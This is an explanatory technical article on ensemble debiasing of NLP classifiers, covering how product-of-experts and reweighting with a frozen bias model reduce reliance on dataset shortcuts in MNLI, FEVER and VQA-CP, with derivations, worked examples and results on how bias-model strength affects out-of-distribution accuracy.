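# How strong should the bias model be? Capacity and shortcut learning in ensemble debiasing

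## What a bias model does in ensemble debiasing

Ensemble debiasing trains a classifier to rely less on accidental patterns in its training data. The standard example comes from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise followed by a hypothesis. The classifier labels a pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. In MNLI, a hypothesis that only reuses words from its premise is usually labeled "entailment", and one with a word like "never" or "nothing" is often labeled "contradiction". A classifier can therefore label many pairs correctly without using the meaning of either sentence.

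These patterns come from the way people wrote the data. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected MNLI's 433,000 pairs by showing crowd workers a premise and asking for three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. A quick way to write an incorrect sentence is to negate the premise, and many workers seem to have done that. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 53.9% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label.

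Counterexamples are rare. In one training split of 206,175 pairs, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 entailments whose hypothesis contains a negation word. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, answer entailment", and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by adding a second crude rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

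Features like these are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The genuine signal predicts the label wherever the task comes up. Accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't show which of the two a model uses, because the shortcut works there as well. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to rely on position. Researchers therefore report both in-distribution accuracy, measured on data drawn like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data where the shortcut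 is absent, random or reversed.

### The two-stage recipe

The usual procedure uses two models. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias model to predict the label from the shortcut alone. They then freeze its parameters and train the main model in combination with it. This combination is meant to discourage the main model from learning patterns that the bias model already captures. At test time, they use only the main model.

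There are two common ways to combine the models. Write $b_k$ for the probability that the bias model gives to class $k$, $p_k$ for the main model's probability, and $y$ for the correct class. A product of experts (PoE) forms a joint prediction

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \hat{p}_y$$

Product of experts (PoE) multiplies the bias model's and main model's probabilities for each class, rescales the results to sum to one, and trains the main model on the errors of this combined prediction. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding log-probabilities, so many papers write PoE as a sum of the two models' logits, the raw scores a model gives each class before conversion to probabilities.

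Reweighting leaves the main model's prediction alone and changes how much each example counts:

$$\text{loss} = -(1 - b_y)\,\log p_y$$

The more confidently the bias model gets an example right, the less that example matters.

Suppose a pair has high word overlap and the bias model gives 0.90 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other labels. If the true label is entailment, the product already gives it 0.90 while the main model is undecided, so the main model has little to gain. If the true label is contradiction, the main model has to favour contradiction over entailment by more than 18 to 1 before the product does. Reweighting gives the pair a weight of 0.10 if the true label is entailment and 0.95 if it is contradiction. With either method, the main model learns mostly from the pairs where the shortcut fails.

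Reweighting and PoE can still perform differently, because reweighting needs some examples on which the bias model is clearly wrong. Clark and colleagues added an artificial token to MNLI that almost always named a wrong label, so it ruled out one of the three classes but didn't help choose between the other two. The bias model then gave the correct class a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, which made the weights almost equal. Once the token was random, reweighting reached only 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for no debiasing. PoE reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with a random token from the start.

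A variant of reweighting raises the weight to a power, $(1 - b_y)^\gamma$, which reduces the influence of easy examples more sharply. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) calls this the debiased focal loss and sets $\gamma$ to 2 by default.

### The test sets

Most experiments on bias models use the same few challenge sets, which are test sets built so that following a particular shortcut gives wrong answers.

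The main challenge set for MNLI is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. It has 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half are entailments and half are not. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The hypothesis either rearranges words from the premise, copies an unbroken run of them, or copies a complete grammatical unit, such as the clause after "if". HANS combines neutral and contradiction into a single non-entailment label, so chance accuracy is 50%.

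A model that follows the overlap rule perfectly also scores 50%, because it gets everything right on one half and everything wrong on the other, so the scores on the two halves are more informative than the average. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base, a pre-trained language model with 110 million parameters, on MNLI in the ordinary way. It got 84.5% on MNLI, 98.1% on the entailed half of HANS and 26.7% on the other half. The last score had a standard deviation of about six points over six runs that differed only in random seed, which is a reason to be careful with small differences on HANS.

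The second dataset, FEVER, was introduced in the 2018 paper *FEVER* and is used for checking claims. Each example pairs a claim with a piece of evidence, and the label records whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. The shortcut is to predict the label from the claim alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without evidence and got 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing the most common label. For instance, 83% of the training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes".

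FEVER-Symmetric is a test set designed so that the claim alone does not predict the label. It starts from 239 claim-evidence pairs. For each pair, a second claim and a second piece of evidence were written by hand to state a contrary fact. For example, one original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and in the new claim and evidence he is American. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, or 956 in all. Every claim is supported in one pair and refuted in another, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims of the ordinary development set to 58.3% on the new pairs. The test set has two versions, and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) evaluates on both, so a score is clear only if the version is given.

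In visual question answering, a model gets an image and a question, but models often answer from the question alone, for example answering "2" to "How many...?" or "white" to "What color is...?". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built VQA-CP by pooling the training and validation questions of an existing dataset, grouping them by question type and correct answer, and assigning each whole group to either the training set or the test set. The most common answer to "What sport...?" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. On version 2 of VQA-CP, a method that always gives the most popular training answer for the question type scores 8.8%, down from 32.1% on the original split. The strongest existing model they tried dropped from 59.7% to 36.3%.

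The shortcut is uninformative in FEVER-Symmetric but nearly reversed in VQA-CP, so a model could gain points on VQA-CP by avoiding common training answers, without making better use of the image. A high score on VQA-CP is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that a model has learned the genuine signal.

### From known shortcuts to weak models

In the earliest versions of the method, researchers knew the shortcut beforehand and designed the bias model to use it. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier on a few overlap features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For VQA-CP, their bias model took only the question type as input, out of 65 possible types.

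Accuracy improved on both test sets, but unevenly. BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.9% with PoE and 69.2% with reweighting, while its MNLI accuracy fell by about one point. On VQA-CP, plain PoE raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. A variant that learns how much weight to give the bias model on each example reached 48.7%. Adding a penalty term raised that to 52.1%, but Clark and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength on the test set.

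In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrived at nearly the same procedure and compared three bias models: a BERT that reads only the hypothesis, a classifier that ignores word order, and a classifier that uses hand-picked features such as word overlap and negation. Using the hand-picked features raised BERT's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on non-entailed HANS pairs from 7.8 to 70.9 where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, and from 0.4 to 41.2 where it copies a run of words. He and colleagues also warned that a classifier that does well without word order has probably learned some genuine signal along with the shortcut, because the words alone narrow down what a sentence can mean.

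Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained the bias model and the main model together instead of freezing the bias model. With a claim-only bias model, PoE raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3% without lowering it on the ordinary development set. With a hypothesis-only bias model on MNLI, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.2% on the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but fell from 61.9% to 60.4% on HANS. The drop on HANS illustrates the main limit of the known-shortcut approach. A bias model that never sees the premise cannot represent word overlap, so the main model could still use it.

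Finding the shortcuts in a new dataset takes time and some luck. In 2020, two groups proposed training a bias model without identifying the shortcuts first. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a copy of the main model for a few epochs on a small random sample (2,000 examples for MNLI). Sanh and colleagues instead trained TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, on the full dataset. Both groups assumed that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, so a weak model would learn the shortcuts and little else.

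There is decent evidence that a small model can learn two well-known shortcuts without being told about them. Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, TinyBERT had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted "entailment" for a pair with high word overlap.

The second half, "and little else", is harder to establish. A sample of confident errors shows which shortcuts the model uses, but not how it gets its correct answers. Overall accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because similar scores can come from quite different mixtures of shortcut and genuine signal. TinyBERT scored 67% on MNLI, and the classifiers of He and colleagues that ignore word order or rely on hand-picked features scored 66.1% and 65.4%.

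This is why researchers began to ask how strong the bias model should be. A hypothesis-only model never receives the premise, however large it is. A generic model receives the same input as the main model, so only its weakness keeps it on the shortcut. Strength is usually called capacity, meaning how complex a pattern a model can learn. Papers mostly measure it by parameter count, as in TinyBERT's 4 million against BERT-base's 110 million. But Utama and colleagues' bias model has as many parameters as their main model and is weak only because it was trained on so little data. Fewer layers, a shorter training run or a restricted input can also weaken a model, and these limits may not be interchangeable.

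Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) state in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that an ideal bias model would output the probability of each label given the shortcut alone. The best possible main model would then predict from the genuine signal alone, provided that the shortcut and the genuine signal are independent once the label is known and the labels are equally common. Real bias models can be less or more confident than this ideal. If a bias model outputs equal probabilities for every class, it has learned nothing, and both formulas reduce to ordinary training, in which the main model can still learn the shortcut. If it predicts every training label with certainty, the main model has nothing left to learn. Researchers have tested which strength between these extremes leaves the main model with the genuine signal and without the shortcut. The direct experiments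 date mostly from 2019 to 2023 and used main models of about BERT's size, which is tiny by current standards.

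## How the bias model's knowledge is subtracted from the main model

Because PoE adds the two models' logits, the main model learns the total minus the bias model's logits. The algebra is simplest with two classes, and it shows how a bias model can be too weak or too strong.

### The gradient on a single example

With two classes, each model needs only one logit, the log-odds it gives to the positive class. Write $m$ for the main model's logit and $w$ for the bias model's. The combined probability of the positive class is $\sigma(m+w)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts log-odds to a probability. For a positive example, the PoE loss and its gradient on the main model's logit are

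$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m+w), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial m} = -\big(1-\sigma(m+w)\big)$$

The size of the gradient is the probability the combined prediction gives to the wrong class. The bias model is frozen, so only $m$ can change to reduce that probability. Negative examples work the same way with the signs reversed.

Sanh and colleagues distinguish three cases by how confident the bias model is and whether it is right. The table gives the size of the gradient on a positive example for an undecided main model ($m=0$) and for one that assigns the correct class 95% probability on its own ($m=3$).

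| Bias model | $w$ | Gradient at $m=0$ | Gradient at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 3 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Unsure | 0 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 | 0.953 | 0.500 |

If the bias model is confident and right, the main model learns very little from the example. If the bias model is unsure, the loss is the same as in ordinary training. If the bias model is confident and wrong, the gradient is large and stays large even after the main model gets the example right. At $m=3$, the gradient is still 0.5, the same as for an undecided model in ordinary training. This is because the main model's log-odds of 3 only cancel the bias model's mistake.

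The bias model's confident mistakes push the main model away from the shortcut, so the method needs some of them. A stronger bias model makes fewer of them and gets more examples confidently right, so the main model receives smaller updates on average. He et al. found that their debiased models converged slowly, and trained BERT for 8 epochs instead of 4 and their other main models for 80 instead of 30.

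With more than two classes, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues show that the gradient depends on the gap between the combined prediction $\hat{p}_k$ and the correct answer for each class $k$. He and colleagues split the loss in a way that makes the effect easier to see:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k b_k\, p_k + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term shrinks as the two models' probabilities overlap less, so it pushes the main model away from the bias model's prediction on every example, including those where the bias model is right for good reasons.

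### What the main model learns with unlimited data

Suppose that an input $x$ turns up many times in the training data and that a fraction $q$ of those examples are positive. The average gradient on $m$ is then $\sigma(m+w) - q$, which is zero when the combined prediction equals $q$. The best logit for the main model is therefore

$$m^*(x) = \log\frac{q}{1-q} - w(x)$$

With two classes, the main model's best logit is the log-odds given the whole input minus the bias model's logit. Xiong and colleagues give the version for any number of classes, in which the main model's best probability for class $k$ is proportional to $P(k \mid x)/b_k$, where $b_k$ is the bias model's probability for that class.

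The subtraction leaves the genuine signal if the log-odds split neatly into parts. Call the shortcut $s$ and the genuine signal $g$. If they are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid s,g)}{P(0 \mid s,g)} = \log\frac{P(s \mid 1)}{P(s \mid 0)} + \log\frac{P(g \mid 1)}{P(g \mid 0)} + \log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}$$

A bias model that predicts perfectly from the shortcut alone outputs the shortcut term plus the last term, which reflects how common each class is. This leaves the genuine signal for the main model.

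Subtracting the bias model's knowledge also removes the class frequencies from the main model. If positive examples were nine times as common as negative ones, the main model would lose log-odds of 2.197 in favour of the positive class, which would have to be added back at test time. Clark et al. (2019) ignored this term because the classes in MNLI are balanced and because, in visual question answering, they wanted to remove the preference for common answers anyway. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) kept the class frequencies as a separate term to avoid counting them in both models.

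The formula for $m^*$ is the same whatever $w$ contains, so if the bias model has learned some genuine signal, training subtracts that too. *Guide the Learner* (2023) objects to PoE for this reason, arguing that relying only on the bias model's output can undermine helpful, unbiased examples.

Sanh and colleagues may have run into this on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a span of text in a passage. PoE with TinyBERT as the bias model lowered BERT's F1 score from 88.7 to 83.1. On an adversarial version, where each passage has an added sentence that looks like an answer, the score rose only from 54.0 to 54.9. Mixing some of the ordinary loss back in raised the scores to 86.5 and 56.8. On the non-entailed half of HANS, the same mixture scored 41.4%, compared with 56.4% for pure PoE. Sanh and colleagues guess that TinyBERT had picked up more useful information on SQuAD, so that removing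 all of it was a mistake.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a task has two equally common classes and two features that are independent given the label. One feature is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training data, which gives log-odds of $\ln 9 = 2.197$. The other is a genuine signal that agrees with the label 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of $\ln 4 = 1.386$.

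If the bias model captures a fraction $a$ of the shortcut's log-odds and a fraction $b$ of the genuine signal's, the main model keeps $(1-a) \times 2.197$ for the shortcut and $(1-b) \times 1.386$ for the genuine signal. When the two features disagree, the main model predicts the label indicated by the feature with the larger value. The last three columns give the main model's accuracy on data where the shortcut works as in training, where it is random, and where it is reversed and agrees with the label 10% of the time.

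| $a$ | $b$ | Shortcut left | Genuine signal left | In distribution | Shortcut random | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.197 | 1.386 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.758 | 1.386 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.099 | 1.386 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.139 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.099 | 0.693 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

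With $a=0.2$, the bias model is too weak to change the main model's answers. It removes some of the shortcut, but what remains still outweighs the genuine signal. The answers change once $a$ passes 0.37. At that point the bias model gives a probability of only 69% where the shortcut warrants 90%, so a fairly poor model of the shortcut can be good enough. Accuracy in distribution falls from 90% to 80%, which is unavoidable because the main model gives up a feature that works there.

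With unlimited data, the subtraction in the row with $a=1$ and $b=0.9$ would be harmless, because accuracy stays at 80% as long as any genuine signal remains. But suppose the main model has one weight for each feature and only 1,000 training examples. The standard error on each weight is then about 0.13, whatever the bias model subtracts, because subtracting a fixed logit removes signal without changing the noise. Only 0.139 of the genuine signal is left, so in roughly two out of five training sets of this size, noise would stop the main model from following it. With the full 1.386, this would almost never happen.

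A bias model that captures genuine signal must also capture the shortcut more accurately. With unlimited data and $b=0$, any $a$ between 0.37 and 1.63 gives the right answers. The range narrows to 0.68 to 1.32 with $b=0.5$, and to 0.94 to 1.06 with $b=0.9$.

As a bias model gets stronger, both $a$ and $b$ should rise. A bias model of intermediate strength is best because $a$ has risen enough but $b$ has not yet risen much. Such a point exists only if the bias model learns the shortcut sooner than the genuine signal, so this argument depends mainly on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn. If the bias model learned both at the same rate, so that $a=b$ throughout, the shortcut would outweigh the genuine signal at every strength until nothing was left of either.

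A smaller model isn't automatically weak enough. Clark and colleagues reported in 2020 that freezing their smaller models and using them as bias models always led to poor results, sometimes close to chance, probably because those models had learned much more than the shortcut.

Training loss doesn't help find the right strength for the bias model. In every row of the table, the sum $m+w$ equals the full log-odds, so with unlimited data the PoE loss is the same whether the bias model is too weak, about right, or so strong that it leaves the main model nothing to learn.

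### Learning the shortcut in reverse

A bias model can also overestimate the shortcut, so that too much is subtracted from the main model. In the last row of the table, the bias model gives the shortcut 1.5 times its true log-odds, so from the shortcut alone it would predict a probability of 96% where 90% is correct. It also captures half of the genuine signal. To compensate for the excess, the main model learns a weight of −1.099 on the shortcut, which outweighs the 0.693 that remains of the genuine signal. The main model then predicts the opposite of what the shortcut indicates on every input, even when both features indicate the same class.

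Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the main model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias model gives that answer a probability higher than its true probability given the whole input. In the example, when both features point to the positive class, the correct probability is 97.3%, but the overconfident bias model gives 98.2%, which is enough to flip the main model's answer.

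The main model should sometimes answer against the more probable class. If the shortcut points to the positive class and the genuine signal to the negative one, the positive class has a probability of 69%. A perfect shortcut-only model gives it 90%, so the main model answers "negative", which is the purpose of debiasing. It becomes a problem when the main model also flips answers that the genuine signal supports. To fix this, Xiong and colleagues propose correcting the bias model's confidence before using it.

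In 2019, Clark and colleagues produced a reversed shortcut by adding a token to the start and end of each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the training examples, the opening token named the correct label 90% of the time, and the closing token was "0". In the other 20%, the opening token was random and the closing token was "1". The bias model received only the opening token, so it was badly overconfident whenever the closing token was "1". The main model received both tokens and learned to compensate. On test examples ending in "1", it gave the class named by the opening token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

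PoE still raised overall out-of-distribution accuracy, from 63.2% without debiasing to 71.9%. The PoE variant that learns how much weight to give the bias model on each example reached 75.8%. It set that weight to almost zero when the closing token was "1" and to about 1.9 otherwise, so the main model had nothing to compensate for.

Reversal can make a challenge set misleading. In the overconfident case, the main model scores 90% where the shortcut is reversed, which is better than the genuine signal alone could do, even though the model ignores that signal completely. The problem is easy to see in this example because in-distribution accuracy falls to 10%. A milder reversal on real data would be harder to spot.

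### How reweighting differs

Reweighting subtracts no logits, but with two classes and unlimited data it ends up in the same place as PoE. Let $\beta = \sigma(w)$ be the bias model's probability for the positive class. Positive examples then get a weight of $1-\beta$ and negative ones a weight of $\beta$, so the main model's best odds are

$$\frac{q\,(1-\beta)}{(1-q)\,\beta}$$

The logarithm of this is $\log\frac{q}{1-q} - w$, as for PoE. In the worked example, a perfect shortcut-only model gives a weight of 0.1 to the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right and 0.9 to the 10% where it is wrong. The two groups then have equal total weight, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

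The drawback of reweighting is that the total weight falls to 18% of its original value. The main model learns little from examples with low weight, including about the genuine signal. PoE also reduces the gradient on such examples, but by an amount that depends on the main model's prediction. Suppose the bias model is confident and right ($w=3$) and the main model is badly wrong ($m=-3$). The PoE gradient is then 0.5, which corrects the main model, but the reweighted gradient is only 0.045 because the weight stays low however wrong the main model is.

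With more than two classes, reweighting and PoE have different optima. The optimal probabilities are proportional to $P(k \mid x)(1-b_k)$ under reweighting and to $P(k \mid x)/b_k$ under PoE. This explains why reweighting did so badly when Clark and colleagues added a token that nearly always named a wrong label. In that case, a well-calibrated bias model gives the named class a probability of 3% and the other two 48.5% each. PoE raises the named class by a factor of about 16 relative to the others, which cancels the token's effect, while reweighting raises it by a factor of only 1.9.

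Xiong and colleagues point out that weighting each example by $1/b_y$ instead would match PoE for any number of classes. But the weights can become very large. If the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the example gets a weight of 100. Large weights are a plausible reason that this method's in-distribution accuracy varied more than PoE's when Xiong and colleagues used a bias model trained on a small sample of MNLI. The standard deviation over five runs was 4.8 points, compared with 0.2 for PoE.

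The crudest form of reweighting deletes every example that the bias model gets right. The bias model is wrong on everything that remains, so the main model can do very well on those examples by learning to do the opposite. He et al. tried this with BERT and a bias model built on hand-picked features. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%, whereas their version of PoE with the same bias model kept 81.7%. On the three parts of HANS, F1 was between 66.0 and 67.3 for non-entailment and between 4.7 and 10.0 for entailment. A classifier that always answers "non-entailment" would score 66.7 and 0, so BERT had learned almost exactly the reverse of the overlap shortcut.

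Papers don't always use these names consistently. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses "product of experts" for a scheme that gives each example less weight the more confident the bias model is, without multiplying any probabilities. The weight ignores whether the bias model is right, so the scheme also gives less weight to the examples the bias model gets confidently wrong, which PoE relies on. And because the weight depends only on the input, not the label, it multiplies the loss for every label equally, so it doesn't change the best predictions for a flexible model with unlimited data.

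The reported effect was small. The main model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. The graph of results against weighting strength is a simulated illustration, so it is not much evidence about the best strength.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation assumes that the main model is flexible enough to represent what is left after the subtraction. He et al. paired main models of different abilities with a bias model that ignores word order. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 84.5% to 82.1%. Decomposable Attention, an older model that compares the words of the two sentences without using their order, fell from 72.2% to 56.3%. The bias model had already captured most of what Decomposable Attention could learn, so the point at which a bias model becomes too strong depends partly on the main model.

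The features also have to be separable, and in real text they often aren't, as He and colleagues' warning about bias models that ignore word order suggests. If word overlap is partly real evidence of entailment, subtracting a bias model that predicts perfectly from overlap will remove that evidence too, and better calibration won't restore it.

The assumption of ample data is probably the least realistic. The derivation assumes each input occurs many times, with both labels in the right proportions. In a real dataset, nearly every input occurs once, and a large network can memorize its label. As $m$ grows on a positive example, the PoE loss approaches $e^{-w} \times e^{-m}$. The bias model's logit $w$ then acts as a fixed weight of $e^{-w}$ on the example, so PoE behaves like reweighting.

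Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting of this kind affects neural networks early in training, but that the effect fades over successive epochs if the network can separate the training data. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) adds that the effect of shifting the logits by a constant fades in the same way without regularization or early stopping.

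More recent theory in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) supports this for linear classifiers with enough dimensions to fit all their training data. After long enough training, a loss that shifts each class's logit by a fixed amount leads to the same classifier as the ordinary loss, the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. These shifts vary only by class, whereas PoE's vary by example, but the approximation above suggests that any fixed shift of limited size would also leave the final classifier unchanged.

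Memorization also changes what the main model learns about the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studied a two-feature task much like the worked example. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the genuine signal was fully reliable but slower to learn. Under ordinary training, the model first learned the shortcut, then switched to the genuine signal to fit the 10% of examples where the shortcut failed. When Bayat and colleagues added random noise unique to each example, the model used the noise to memorize that 10% and kept the shortcut. They prove the same result for linear models under certain conditions.

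A bias model that memorizes is just as much of a problem, since it will be confident and right on every training example whether or not the shortcut works there. Bayat and colleagues avoid this by training two networks on random halves of the data and using each network's predictions only on the half it was not trained on. They calibrate these predictions and add their logarithms to the main model's logits, as in PoE. Accuracy on the worst-performing group in MNLI rose from 67.9% to 74.6%, with groups defined by the label and whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

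They also report a small test in which shifting the logits changes the final classifier and reweighting does not. But the shift in that test grows with the size of the main model's weights, while a frozen bias model's logit stays fixed. In PoE as most researchers use it, the subtraction probably depends on ending training before memorization takes over. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs with a penalty on large weights, and may well have stopped early enough.

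## What happens when the bias model is too strong

A bias model is too strong when it has learned so much of the genuine signal that the main model can't learn enough of that signal. Sanh and colleagues tested this most directly by pairing the same main model, BERT-base (110 million parameters), with frozen BERT bias models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. Most of their experiments use the smallest bias model, TinyBERT, so its results are the baseline for judging the larger ones.

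### Results with the smallest bias model

On HANS, TinyBERT behaves almost exactly like the overlap rule. After three epochs of training on MNLI, it got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right and 0.4% of the non-entailed ones. With TinyBERT as the bias model, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, but its accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Its average accuracy across the two halves rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

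The effect depended on the type of pair. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 53.5% on non-entailed pairs where the hypothesis copies a complete grammatical unit, but only from 10.0% to 35.7% where it copies an unbroken run of words. Accuracy fell most on entailed pairs with rearranged words, from 99.5% to 71.9%, with a standard deviation of 11 points over six runs.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, repeated the experiment with three random seeds and found a smaller gain. BERT's average on HANS rose from 63.9% to 66.9%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.0%. They also sorted the pairs in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, by the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. Ordinary BERT strongly favoured "entailment" only when every hypothesis word appeared in the premise. When fewer than 20% did, it had the opposite bias, getting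 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. PoE with TinyBERT did not reduce this opposite bias, so the benefit seems limited to a fairly narrow set of pairs.

Results on other test sets were mixed. Sanh and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.0%, about half the gain that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got from a claim-only bias model. On MNLI's "hard" test set, which contains only pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, PoE made no clear difference (76.5%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary training). When Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI instead, PoE raised accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a dataset built from science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 78.1% on SNLI's hard test set and from 55.3% to 49.3% on the diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language tests.

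They also tested TinyBERT on a shortcut they created by putting a digit in front of each hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI training pairs. The digit indicated the correct label with a probability they could vary, and otherwise indicated one of the two wrong labels. TinyBERT learned to rely on the digit without being given any information about the shortcut. When the digit was right at least 60% of the time, BERT trained with PoE performed better than BERT trained normally.

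As that probability approached 100%, PoE's accuracy fell too, because almost no counterexamples were left to learn from. If the digit indicates the correct label 99% of the time, only about 200 of the 20,000 pairs are counterexamples. Even a bias model that captures the shortcut perfectly can't help much with so few.

Sanh and colleagues describe the digit in the test data as random, yet TinyBERT's test accuracy fell to 0% when the training digit was right 90% of the time. If the test digit were chosen evenly from the three labels, a model that followed it would score about 33%. The score of 0% suggests that the test digits always indicated a wrong label. In that case, a main model could have raised its accuracy by learning to avoid the label that the digit indicated.

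### Putting some of the ordinary loss back

If the bias model has taken too much, one remedy is to add some of the ordinary loss to the PoE loss. Sanh and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.3 and the PoE loss a weight of 1. With two classes and unlimited data, and with $\alpha$ as the weight on the ordinary loss, the main model's logit $m$ then settles where

$$\alpha\,\big(\sigma(m) - q\big) + \big(\sigma(m+w) - q\big) = 0$$

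Suppose that the true probability of the positive class, $q$, is 90% and the bias model already predicts exactly that. With PoE alone, the main model predicts 50% and contributes nothing. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it predicts about 71%. The mixture restores to the main model part of whatever the bias model had learned, whether genuine signal or shortcut.

On HANS, the mixture's accuracy was 15 points lower than pure PoE's on the non-entailed half but higher on the entailed half, at 94.5% compared with 81.1%. Its average was 67.9%, less than a point below pure PoE and well within the variation between runs. Its MNLI accuracy was two points higher, at 83.3%. Overall, the mixture seems at least as good as pure PoE here.

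The case for the mixture is clearer on SQuAD, where it beat pure PoE on both the ordinary and the adversarial version. It also helped on a second adversarial version, whose added sentences were not chosen to fool any particular model. BERT's F1 there was 58.8 with ordinary training, 58.4 with PoE and 61.0 with the mixture.

Adding even a little of the ordinary loss improved both scores. With a weight of 0.1, Sanh and colleagues got 85.4 on SQuAD and 56.7 on the first adversarial version, compared with 83.1 and 54.9 for pure PoE. With a weight of 1.9, the scores were 88.1 and 55.1. The best weight is uncertain because the differences are a few points and were reported without standard deviations.

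Sanh and colleagues guessed that TinyBERT had learned more useful information on SQuAD. This is plausible even though its F1 there was only 41.1. A SQuAD answer can be any span of the passage, so guessing would score close to zero, and a model that reaches 41.1 has learned a fair amount about where answers are. On MNLI, guessing gets a third of the pairs right. Judging a bias model's strength therefore requires comparing its score with chance.

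### Larger bias models

Sanh and colleagues then replaced TinyBERT with larger versions of BERT. They report that the main model's out-of-distribution accuracy rose with the size of the bias model up to a point, while its in-distribution accuracy fell slightly at first and then sharply. They conclude that stronger bias models favour out-of-distribution generalization at the expense of in-distribution performance, but their results for the largest bias model don't support this.

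| Bias model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| 4 million parameters | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| 41 million parameters | 28% | 3% | 97% | 50% |
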